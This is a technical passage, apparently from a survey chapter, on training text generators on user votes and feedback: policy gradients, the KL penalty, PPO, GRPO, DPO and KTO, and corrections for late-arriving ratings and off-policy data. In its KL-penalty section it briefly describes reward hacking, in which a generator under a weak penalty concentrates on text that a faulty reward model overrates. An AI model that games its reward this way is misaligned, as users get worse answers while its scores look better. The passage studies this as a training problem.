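The input can also be written feedback. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become a reward of 0.8, although they describe different answers. They train a model on logged triples of instruction, answer and feedback, with the feedback placed before the instruction. At generation time, developers supply the feedback they want the answer to receive, for example that the code is correct and efficient. In a second stage, the model writes new answers under such positive feedback, gets new feedback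 on them and trains again. In pilot experiments, this method matched or beat rejection sampling and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Comments from real users may be less helpful. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took user feedback from two large collections of chatbot conversations and tested whether training on the content of the feedback worked better than using only whether it was positive or negative. It did for short questions written by researchers, but not for longer, more complex ones.

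Conditioning needs only single labels or comments, and its first stage can use an old log. It also handles late votes well if the site trains on two labels, "upvoted" and "no upvote yet". Texts whose upvotes haven't arrived are mixed only into the second group, which the site never asks the generator to produce. Further rounds are slower because they need feedback on new texts.

### Policy gradients

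Policy-gradient methods adjust the generator directly in whichever direction raises the average reward. They usually maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x), \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

which is AdLlama's objective without the length penalty. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the generator from before this training, and $\beta$ again sets the strength of the penalty.

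The difficulty is that the reward model scores finished texts, and no small change to a finished text shows how to adjust the generator's parameters $\theta$. The generator's probabilities, however, do change smoothly with its parameters. For one prompt, the average reward is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is

$$\sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

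Developers can estimate the right-hand side by sampling answers. For each sample, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes the answer more probable, and the reward decides how far to move. The REINFORCE algorithm also subtracts a baseline $b(x)$, typically the average reward:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(r(x, y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

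The baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities always sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to 0, but it makes individual updates much less erratic. The raw log odds for the three answers about the tap are −3.9, −2.9 and −1.9. Without a baseline, every sampled answer would become less probable, even the best one, and only the average over many samples would change the probabilities in the right direction. Subtracting the mean score of −3.4 gives −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the list and the joke become more probable whenever they are sampled, and the paragraph becomes less probable. These differences from the baseline are called advantages. To include the KL penalty, developers commonly subtract $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each text's reward.

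The expectation is taken over texts from the current generator, so every update changes which texts need scores. If the example site used real votes and waited fourteen days for them to mature before each update, a thousand updates would take 38 years. A reward model removes this wait if its only input is the text. The reward model in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) also takes users' behaviour as an input, so developers have to show new answers to users in every round of training.

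### What the KL penalty does

For any reward and any $\beta$ above zero, the generator that maximizes the penalized objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta} \,/\, Z(x).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a single prompt, the objective can be rearranged into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

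With $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the original probabilities of the paragraph, the list and the joke by 1, 2.7 and 7.4 before rescaling them. With $\beta = 0.25$, it multiplies them by 1, 55 and 2,981. The last column of the table is for the case where the reward model is wrong about the joke, and its real chance of an upvote is only 2%.

| Generator | Paragraph | List | Joke | Shift in nats | Predicted upvote rate | Real rate if the joke gets 2% |
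|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Best of four | 13% | 53% | 34% | 0.52 | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 28% | 38% | 34% | 0.30 | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.2% | 5% | 95% | 2.02 | 12.6% | 2.2% |

With the weaker penalty, the predicted rate triples while the real rate falls below its starting value. Moderate optimization helps somewhat even with this faulty reward model, because it also shifts probability from the paragraph to the list. Strong optimization concentrates probability on the text with the highest score, which here is the one the reward model overrates. This is reward hacking, and it resembles what happened to AdLlama when training ran too long. The penalty limits the damage by keeping the generator close to the texts the reward model learned from.

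Fine-tuning on upvoted answers fits the same formula, with $\log P(\text{upvote})$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$. Luo and colleagues derive this equivalence for conditioning on positive feedback. A second round, trained on votes for the new generator's answers, would weight each answer by its chance of an upvote a second time, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.5$. A site can keep strengthening the effect this way, but it has to wait for new votes before each round. With a reward model, it only has to choose a smaller $\beta$.

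### PPO and GRPO

REINFORCE uses each batch of texts for one update and then discards it. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, takes several steps on the same batch, which saves the cost of generating new texts. After the first step the generator no longer matches the version that wrote the batch, so PPO tracks the ratio $\rho$ between each token's current probability and its probability when the batch was written. With $A$ for the advantage, it maximizes the average of

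$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A\big).$$

The clip function holds the ratio between $1 - \varepsilon$ and $1 + \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, training stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it has risen by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once it has fallen by 20%. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch can move the generator, while the KL penalty limits how far the generator moves over all of training. PPO also trains another network, the value model, which predicts the remaining reward at each token and supplies the baseline.

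Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, removes the value model. It draws a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If four draws produce two plain paragraphs, a list and a joke, their scores are 0, 0, 1 and 2, and their advantages are −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. Anything that raises all the scores equally, such as a popular question, cancels out. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and usually adds the KL penalty to the loss rather than to the reward.

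Dividing by the standard deviation is risky with a weak reward model. If three answers score 0 and the fourth scores 0.01, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73, which is more than the joke got for leading by a full point. Noise in the scores can therefore cause large updates. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division.

GRPO can't easily run on user votes directly, because a reader normally sees one answer to a question rather than four. Even if the site collected votes on four answers, 85% of the groups would contain no upvote and produce no update. Both GRPO and PPO therefore rely on a reward model to score fresh texts, and the reward model can learn from single votes or pairs in an old log. Delay affects both methods by making that log older. Computing the gradient from old answers is harder, because it requires a correction for the difference between the model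 that wrote them and the model being trained.

### DPO

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, does away with both the separate reward model and the sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the optimal generator and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log m_{\pi^*}(x, y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $m_{\pi^*}(x, y)$ is the text's probability under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under the reference model. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for a real generator. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels. Putting the generator $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and writing $m_\theta$ for its multiple, turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the generator:

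$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log m_\theta(x, y_w) - \beta \log m_\theta(x, y_l)\big).$$

At the start, the generator is identical to the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the generator's implied prediction for every pair is 50/50. Each step then makes the winner more probable relative to the loser, with the largest steps on pairs the generator currently ranks wrongly. In the experiments, which used models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

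The unknown $Z$ terms cancel only when both answers respond to the same prompt. The example site has one answer per question, so it has no such pairs, and the terms would not cancel if an upvoted answer about taps were compared with an unvoted one about taxes. A site that shows different answers to different readers can build pairs. It can use votes of any age, as long as both answers have had time to collect them. If only one answer has a vote so far, a later vote on the other may produce a tie.

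DPO also has a weakness that matters more when the log is old. Its loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser, and training often lowers the probability of both, with the loser's falling further. The lost probability may go to texts that no user has rated. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that methods that sample from the current model during training clearly outperformed those that learn from a fixed dataset. Online versions of DPO narrow this gap by generating new pairs as they train, but they need immediate judgments of those pairs, which users who vote late can't provide.

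### KTO

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, is a closer match for user ratings because it accepts single answers marked good or bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO first measures how far the generator has moved towards an answer, $r_\theta(x, y) = \log m_\theta(x, y)$, where $m_\theta$ is the same multiple as in DPO. It compares this with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of the KL divergence between the generator and the reference model. The value of an example is then

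$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x, y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good,} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x, y))\big) & \text{if it is bad,} \end{cases}$$

and training maximizes the average value. A good answer has to become more probable by more than the generator's general drift, so the generator can't succeed by changing everything at once.

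The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples a total weight 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. On the example site, which has 24 answers without an upvote for each answer with one, $\lambda_D$ would be between 24 and 36 if $\lambda_U$ is 1. In one test, they discarded 90% of the good examples, and the resulting model still beat one trained with DPO on the full data. In another, they kept only one answer per prompt, so no pairs remained. That model beat its reference texts 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

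These tests used answers that somebody had judged worse than an alternative, whereas most "bad" answers in a user log are unrated. Wang, Yang and colleagues make this objection to all methods that sort clicks, copies and skips into positive and negative (*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, 2026). Such feedback has no definite negatives, and some answers are less likely to draw a reaction whatever their quality. They propose a reward model that estimates which of four hidden groups each example belongs to, and it improved the generators trained on it.

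Delay makes the problem worse for KTO. A good answer on the example site counts as a bad example with a weight of 1 until its vote arrives, and then as a good example with a weight of at least 24. KTO gives little weight to examples that strongly contradict the generator, which protects it from some wrong labels. But this protection is weakest at the start of training, when $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both zero and the logistic curve is steepest. KTO can learn from a log of any age as long as the labels are mature.

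### Current practice

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, and it soon became the standard way to train open models on preferences. Lambert says it performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning but still recommends that most developers start with it, because it is simple and the choice of data usually matters more than the algorithm. Researchers also continue to extend KTO. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing them in order.

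Most recent preference data comes from other models, not from users. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models released in 2025, the developers used answers from a large Qwen model as the preferred examples and answers from a very small one as the rejected examples. Developers train the reasoning models that renewed interest in reinforcement learning mainly on problems with checkable answers, and many have switched off the KL penalty. A site that trains on votes has less reason to switch it off, because a model of readers' votes is much easier to exploit than a program that checks mathematical answers.

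Both kinds of training avoid late ratings by using labels that are available immediately. If users' reactions matter, a site can follow AdLlama and KARMA instead. The example site could run PPO against a reward model trained on its 76,000 mature records, or use KTO on the records directly. KTO would remove the need for a reward model, but without one the site could not score the new answers that the generator begins to write.

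## Telling a late rating from no rating

The 76,000 mature records leave out the latest fourteen days. If the site deployed a new generator last week, the records include none of its answers. To learn from newer answers, the site has to interpret missing votes. A zero can mean that readers disliked the answer, liked it without voting, never opened it or haven't voted yet.

After one day, only $1 - e^{-1/2}$, or 39%, of the eventual upvotes have arrived. A thousand answers that will end up with 40 upvotes have about 16, so a true rate of 4% looks like 1.6%. Suppose the site deploys a better generator whose answers have a 5% chance of an upvote. After a day its observed rate is 2.0%, so it seems half as good as the old generator, whose final rate is 4%. It would need a true rate above 10% to look better at that point.

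A reward model trained on both sets of answers has the same error. Phrases typical of the new generator appear with low upvote rates, so the reward model scores them 0.73 lower in log odds, when it should score them 0.23 higher. Training on that reward would push the generator back towards its predecessor's style. If all the answers in the log were equally old, late votes would do much less damage, because every answer would be missing the same share of its votes and the ranking would stay the same. Late votes distort the ranking when an answer's age is related to how it is written, which happens every time the generator changes.

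The site could compare the two generators at the same age. After a day, the old one had 1.6% and the new one 2.0%, but chance could easily produce this difference of four upvotes in a thousand answers. Dividing 2.0% by 0.39 removes the bias that late votes cause and recovers the true 5% on average, but it also magnifies the noise. The correction can't supply the information in votes that haven't come, so the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the same thousand answers once their labels are mature.

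### Waiting windows

The usual practice is to wait a fixed time and then treat every unrated answer as a zero. On the example site, the length of the wait has the following effects.

| Wait | Upvotes that have arrived | Apparent upvote rate | Chance that an unrated answer will still get an upvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 39% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 3 days | 78% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 7 days | 97% | 3.9% | 0.13% |
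| 14 days | 99.9% | 4.0% | 0.004% |

Most research on the trade-off between accurate labels and fresh data comes from online advertising, where companies predict clicks and conversions (purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants). *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) studied video ads on Twitter, now X, where even a five-minute delay in updating the model could be very damaging. But waiting only a short time for a click before labeling an ad also hurt the model. Its relative cross entropy, the percentage by which its cross-entropy is lower than that of always predicting the average rate, was 8.0 with a one-hour wait and 11.2 with a nine-hour wait.

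Some delays are too long for any practical waiting window. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) examined a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo. About 30% of conversions came within an hour of the click, but half took more than a day and 13% more than two weeks. Ad campaigns change so quickly that a model trained on data at least two weeks old would miss many current campaigns.

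Days may also be the wrong unit for the waiting period. An answer that nobody opens for a week is effectively still new, so a site that logs views can wait for a number of views instead, much as the AdLlama researchers required a minimum number of showings. Counting views identifies the answers that nobody has seen, but no waiting period, in days or views, can distinguish readers who disliked an answer from readers who liked it but left without rating it. The site needs another signal for that, such as a downvote.

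The same window has to apply to upvoted and unrated answers, whatever its length. Suppose the site adds an answer to the training data as soon as it gets an upvote, but adds unrated answers only after fourteen days. A 28-day log supplies 13,440 zeros and 560 upvotes from its older half, but only about 480 upvotes and no zeros from its newer half. The apparent upvote rate is 7.2%, nearly twice the true rate.

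*MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) reports this bias in models trained on Criteo data. The true conversion rate was about 4.9%, and a standard neural network's average prediction was off by 3.4 percentage points. The researchers then shifted all of the network's scores by the same constant, which raised its relative cross entropy from 28.9 to 36.7, matching their own more elaborate method. They consider this figure optimistic because the shift depends on a calibration set that may not match later data. Still, most of the error was a constant offset, which does not affect a generator trained on log odds.

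### Modelling the vote and the wait together

A site can also use recent answers without treating their labels as final. Olivier Chapelle proposed a way to do this in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), for conversions that could happen as late as a month after an ad appeared. For the example site, the method would fit two quantities at the same time: $p$, the probability that an answer ever gets an upvote, and $\tau$, the average wait if it does. Both can depend on the prompt and the text.

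An answer can be unrated at age $t$ in two ways. Either it will never get an upvote, which has probability $1 - p$, or it will get one later, which has probability $p\,e^{-t/\tau}$ if waits are exponential. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an unrated answer will still get an upvote is

$$P(\text{upvote later} \mid \text{none by age } t) = \frac{p\,e^{-t/\tau}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-t/\tau}}.$$

With $p = 0.04$, $\tau = 2$ and $t = 1$, this is $0.0243 / 0.9843$, or about 2.5%. Of the day's 1,000 answers, about 984 are unrated after a day, and about 24 of those will later get an upvote. The chance is higher for better answers. An answer with a 13% chance of an upvote at publication still has an 8.3% chance after a day without one.

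The loss for training follows from the same two cases. Writing $d$ for the wait before an upvote that has arrived, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{upvoted}} \left[\log p - \log \tau - \frac{d}{\tau}\right] - \sum_{\text{unrated}} \log\left[1 - p + p\,e^{-t/\tau}\right].$$

For an answer published a moment ago, the last bracket equals 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the answer has no effect on training. For a very old answer, the bracket shrinks to $1 - p$, which gives the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a zero. In between, the older an unrated answer is, the more strongly it counts as evidence of failure. After training, the site keeps the model of $p$ as its reward model and discards the model of $\tau$.

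Developers can minimize this loss directly or use the expectation-maximization algorithm. The algorithm first uses the current model to calculate each unrated answer's chance of a later upvote. It then retrains the model, counting a day-old unrated answer as 2.5% of an upvoted answer and 97.5% of a failed one. The retrained model gives more accurate chances, and the two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

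The method's weakness is that a low upvote rate with fast votes is hard to distinguish from a high rate with slow votes. If 2% of answers eventually got an upvote, after an average wait of about fifteen and a half hours, a thousand answers would also have 16 upvotes after one day. About 11 would come in the first half of the day and 5 in the second, compared with 9 and 7 on the example site. We can't tell these patterns apart from a single day's votes. The estimate of $\tau$ therefore has to come mainly from older answers, and it will be wrong if votes on new answers arrive at a different pace.

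Real waits also tend not to be exponential. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, point out that waits are often periodic, because people are online at certain hours. They replaced the exponential curve with a flexible one whose shape is learned from the data, which improved predictions on real conversions. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, add that waits differ between advertisers and can change over time.

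Tejera Vicente and colleagues avoid choosing a curve by dividing the wait into periods. For each period $b$, their model predicts $h_b$, the chance of a conversion in that period if none has come before. The chance of ever getting one is

$$p = 1 - \prod_{b}(1 - h_b).$$

The example site could use day 1, days 2 to 3 and days 4 to 14. The chances for these periods are 1.57%, 1.56% and 0.92%, which combine to 4.0%. The site can estimate the first chance from yesterday's answers, whose first day is over, while it waits for older answers to complete the later periods. After the better generator has run for a day, its answers raise the first chance to 1.97%. If the other two chances still come from the old generator's answers, the combined estimate is 4.4%, which is below the true 5% but above the old generator's 4.0%.

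On the Criteo data, a version that added only these periods had a relative cross entropy of 36.3, and the importance weighting of Yasui and colleagues, described next, reached 36.4. On two private datasets with short waits, where less than 1% of the training records were incomplete, correcting for delay barely changed the average prediction.

### Reweighting labels that may change

Importance weighting leaves the model and its loss alone and changes how much each record counts. After one day the example site has 16 upvoted answers where there should be 40, and 984 unrated ones where there should be 960 failures. It can fix both totals by multiplying the upvoted answers by 2.54 and the unrated ones by 0.975. In general, the weights are

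$$w_{\text{upvoted}} = \frac{1}{P(\text{vote has arrived} \mid \text{upvote eventually})}, \qquad w_{\text{unrated}} = 1 - P(\text{upvote later} \mid \text{unrated}).$$

Yasui and colleagues proved that, given enough data, training with the correct weights gives the same result as training on mature labels. To estimate the weights, they pretend that the log ended some days earlier than it did. They know whether each conversion in the log came before or after the pretended end, and they train models to predict this from the record's features and age. They don't need to assume anything about how the delays are distributed.

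They compared their weighting method with Chapelle's model on seven sets of Criteo data. Log loss fell from 0.4076 with no correction to 0.3989 with Chapelle's model and 0.3928 with the weights. A measure of ranking rose from 0.635 to 0.648 with either correction. Training took about 2 hours in total with the weights and 140 with Chapelle's model.

In a two-week live test, ads chosen with the weighted model brought in 31% more conversions, but total ad spending rose 28%. The cost per conversion fell by only 2%, which could be chance. The old model had underestimated conversion rates and therefore bid too little, so most of the gain came from buying more advertising.

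Twitter's system adds every ad to the training data as a negative the moment it appears, then adds a second, positive copy if someone clicks. The model is never out of date, but every clicked ad is in the data twice with opposite labels. If the true click probability is $p$, there are $p$ positive copies for every negative one, so the share of positives is $b = p/(1+p)$. Ktena and colleagues recover the true probability by inverting this:

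$$p = \frac{b}{1 - b}.$$

Another method is to give each negative copy a smaller weight. With a 4% click rate, 1,000 ads produce 1,000 negative copies and 40 positive ones, so weighting each negative by 0.96 restores the correct total of 960 negatives. The click probability $p$ isn't known in advance, so the method uses the model's current estimate, and the paper shows that this still leads to the correct probability.

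In offline tests on 668 million ads, these corrections raised the relative cross entropy of Twitter's deep model from 7.8 to about 13.5, compared with 12.1 for Chapelle's loss. On the smaller Criteo dataset, neither correction beat ordinary training by a meaningful amount. During a one-week live test, the corrected models earned about 55% more revenue per thousand requests. The click rate also rose by 23%, which suggests that the revenue gain didn't come only from showing more ads.

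Twitter's method has a serious limitation for text generators. Its formula removes the duplicates but doesn't allow for votes that are still to come. On an ordinary day, the example site would add 1,000 negative copies for new answers and 40 positive copies for upvotes on answers of all ages, so the corrected rate would be 4%. But on the day after the better generator starts, its answers have contributed 1,000 negative copies and 20 positive ones, so the corrected rate is 2%, the same misleading figure as before. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge that the false negatives always reach the model before the positives do. This matters less for ads that attract clicks within minutes than for answers whose votes take days.

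### Waiting or estimating

A better prediction is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Shen and Jaillet (2026), in *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, tested this with a reinforcement learning system that sets room prices in simulated hotels. Guests cancel or change their bookings one to fourteen days later, so the system doesn't know immediately how much revenue a price produced. One version waited for the final figures, while another used a model of guests' behaviour to estimate the delayed part of the revenue and learned from the estimate at once.

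The simulator was based on 61,619 real bookings, and the results come from 1,088 training runs. In stable conditions, waiting and estimating showed no detectable difference. When demand or competition shifted in ways the model could represent, estimating did significantly better in five of ten scenarios, by up to 12.4%. When guests behaved in ways the model couldn't represent, estimating lowered revenue by 1.4% to 2.6%.

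A site has little reason to estimate missing votes if it rarely changes its generator, and more if it changes it weekly. The estimates are only as accurate as the site's model of how readers vote, and a new generator may make that model wrong.

### The cost of delay in bandit problems

Bandit theory studies repeated choices where the learner sees only the result of the option it picked. The standard measure is regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. When results arrive without delay, good algorithms keep the worst-case regret after $T$ choices on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero.

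Joulani, György and Szepesvári studied the effect of delay in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013). According to *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), this line of research has established that if the delay is unrelated to the reward, a learner can achieve nearly the same regret as without delay, plus an amount that depends on the delay. Suppose the example site must choose between two styles of answer, one upvoted 4% of the time and the other 5%, and receives no ratings for fourteen days. Even if it picks the worse style every time, it loses 10 upvotes a day, or 140 in total. The loss happens once and doesn't grow if the site runs for another year.

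The theory is harder when a missing result could mean either a delay or a failure. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet addressed this in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017). As Ktena and colleagues describe it, one version of their model lets a conversion arrive after any length of time, so a zero could always still become a conversion. In the other, the learner can't see conversions that come more than $m$ steps after the choice, so it can never tell them from failures. Delays longer than $m$ steps are called censored. Both versions assume that the learner knows how the delays are distributed, which in practice means estimating the distribution from old records.

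Censoring does little harm if the learner only has to rank its options. Let $\kappa_m$ be the share of votes that arrive within the window. With a one-day window, $\kappa_m$ is 0.39 and the two styles appear to have rates of 1.6% and 2.0%, still in the right order. But if the site publishes only answers with at least a 3% chance of an upvote, it has to multiply that threshold by $\kappa_m$, or it will reject both styles. An error in the estimated delay then shifts the threshold and leads to wrong decisions.

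Vernade and colleagues later extended the approach to options described by $d$ numerical features, with a regret of order $d\sqrt{T} + md$. The delay term is now multiplied by the number of features, because the learner has more to learn before it can choose well. A fourteen-day window on the example site covers 14,000 answers, and a modest description of a text might use 1,000 features. The delay term is then 14 million answers, ignoring constants, which is far more than the site publishes in a decade. The guarantee therefore has no practical value here, although it describes the worst case and a real system may learn much faster.

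Delay can do more harm when several learners adapt to one another. In *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025) analysed a simple two-player game in which a standard algorithm has constant total regret. With a one-step delay, its regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. They restored constant regret by giving more weight to the algorithm's prediction of the next reward. Generators that compete for the same readers' votes could face a similar problem, though they don't use this algorithm and their competition is much more complicated.

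### Feedback only on what the system kept

Readers can't vote on an answer the site never published. If the site drafts four answers and publishes only the one its reward model scores highest, it gets no votes on the other three. A reward model that underrates a style can therefore prevent the votes that would correct it. Theorists call this one-sided feedback. They also call it apple tasting, because a shopper finds out whether an apple is good only by buying it.

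Ji and colleagues study one-sided, delayed feedback in assistants' memory. An assistant extracts facts from its conversations with a user but can store only a limited number. A stored fact counts as useful if the assistant retrieves it in a later conversation and a language model judges that it helped with the answer. A stored fact that hasn't been used yet may still prove useful, but the assistant never gets a result for a fact it discarded.

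Their method estimates each fact's usefulness from a set of numerical features, counting a fact as useful if a confirmed use comes within a fixed window. It stores a fact if an optimistic estimate of its usefulness passes a threshold, which it adjusts by $\kappa_m$. The estimate's allowance for uncertainty includes an extra term for stored facts whose results are still pending, so the method experiments more while it waits. It starts from a rule learned on other users' completed records.

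The researchers tested the method on synthetic conversations of 20 users. The table gives the percentage of useful retrievals for which the fact was still in memory, on the longer of two benchmarks.

| Method | Room for 120 facts | Room for 500 | Room for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store every fact | 20.2 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
| Learn only from the user's own late feedback | 20.8 | 51.2 | 74.4 |
| Fixed rule learned from other users | 24.7 | 55.2 | 75.0 |
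| Rule from other users, adjusted by late feedback | 25.2 | 56.1 | 76.5 |

Late feedback alone scored only about half a point better than storing everything. With small memories, most of the gain came from the other users' records. Late feedback added 1.5 points to the fixed rule at the largest memory size, but made the result very slightly worse with room for 250 facts. This supports a similar order on the example site, which could train its reward model on mature records first and then adjust it with recent votes.

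Feedback can also go missing because a system can't keep track of every pending result. In *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, Wang and Simeone (2026) study question answering where human annotators check answers slowly and can have only a few in progress. Their system returns a set of candidate answers and adjusts its size to keep the error rate near a target. It selects questions for checking at random and weights each observed result by one over its probability of being observed, so a result with a one-in-four chance counts four times. The number of pending results it must track grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. A site that pays people to check some of its unrated answers could use the same weighting if it picks those answers at random.

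### Applying the corrections to text generators

The advertising methods apply most directly to the reward model, which also predicts user reactions. The example site could include the latest fourteen days of records if it replaced its cross-entropy loss with Chapelle's, or kept the loss and weighted the records. This would add about 480 upvotes to the 3,040 in the mature records, an increase of 16%. The benefit is modest while the generator stays the same, but after a change of generator, only the recent records contain the new generator's answers.

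The same calculation can correct KTO, which otherwise treats every unrated answer as a bad example. A day-old unrated answer has a 2.5% chance of a later upvote, and good examples have a weight of 24, so the site could give the answer a weight of 0.6 (0.025 × 24) as a good example and 0.98 as a bad one. At the start of training, equal weights have equal effects, so the good part cancels most of the push against the answer. After seven days, the good part falls to 0.03, and the answer counts almost entirely as a bad example.

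The large gains in the live advertising tests are a poor guide to what a text generator would gain. An advertising system bases its bids on the predicted probability, so it loses money if every prediction is too low by the same factor. That error hardly affects a generator trained on log odds.

Bandit guarantees fit text generators less closely. The simplest ones assume a fixed set of options that the learner can try repeatedly, but a generator rarely produces the same long answer twice. It can learn about an answer only from votes on similar ones, and training keeps changing which answers it produces.

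The assumption that delay is unrelated to quality is also doubtful for text. Suppose that detailed instructions have a 5% chance of an upvote after an average wait of four days, because readers try them before voting, while jokes have a 4% chance after an average wait of one day. When both are a day old, 1.1% of the instructions and 2.5% of the jokes have been upvoted. The instructions take the lead only after more than six days, so comparing texts of equal age favours the wrong style for most of a week. Ji and colleagues cite several recent papers on delays that are related to the rewards, but they assume that the two are independent in their own guarantee.

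Chapelle's model can handle this case if it lets the average wait depend on the text. But it needs records of instructions old enough to include late votes before it can learn that instructions get their votes slowly. A generator that has just started writing instructions has no such records, so its early results will look worse than they are, even after the correction.

None of the experiments described here trained a text generator on late ratings. Ji and colleagues come closest, but they trained a small scoring rule for an assistant's memory and took their labels from a language model instead of users. A site that adopts one of these corrections should therefore test it on its own log. It can hide all votes cast after some past date, estimate the final upvote rates from the remaining data, and compare the estimates with the actual rates. The most informative dates are those just after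 a change of generator, when the estimates depend most on the correction and the fewest relevant records are available.

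## Training on ratings of an older model's text

A generator in training may have changed many times before one of the example site's answers has a mature label. Reinforcement learning researchers call data on-policy if the current version of the generator wrote the texts, and off-policy if an older version or another model did. Late ratings are off-policy unless the site stops training while it waits for them. A vote on an old answer is still a true record of what a reader thought, but a training method designed for on-policy data will use it incorrectly.

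### Why the policy gradient needs current text

The policy gradient is an average over the answers that the current generator would write. If the site estimates it from that generator's own answers, each kind of answer appears in the right proportion. The estimate is then unbiased, so any errors in single batches cancel out over many batches. Answers from an older generator come in the old proportions, which biases the estimate, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias.

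The dripping tap example shows how training on votes for an older generator's answers can go wrong. Suppose training has moved the shares of paragraphs, lists and jokes from 60%, 30% and 10% to 28%, 38% and 34%, and the site now trains directly on votes. With upvote chances of 2%, 5% and 13%, the average has risen from 4% to 6.9%. Lists, at 5%, are now below average, so votes on the new generator's answers would make them less probable. But votes on the old generator's answers, measured against the old average of 4%, would make lists more probable, and collecting more of those votes would not correct the error.

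Part of this error comes from the mix of answers and part from the average used as the baseline. *COPC* (2026) calls outdated learning signals "advantage staleness" and corrects them separately from the weights on old texts. Its method still outperformed others when the texts were 64 updates old.

### Importance ratios

The standard correction gives each old text a weight. If $\mu$ is the generator that wrote the text and $\pi$ is the current one, the weight is the importance ratio

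$$w(x, y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})}{\mu(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})}.$$

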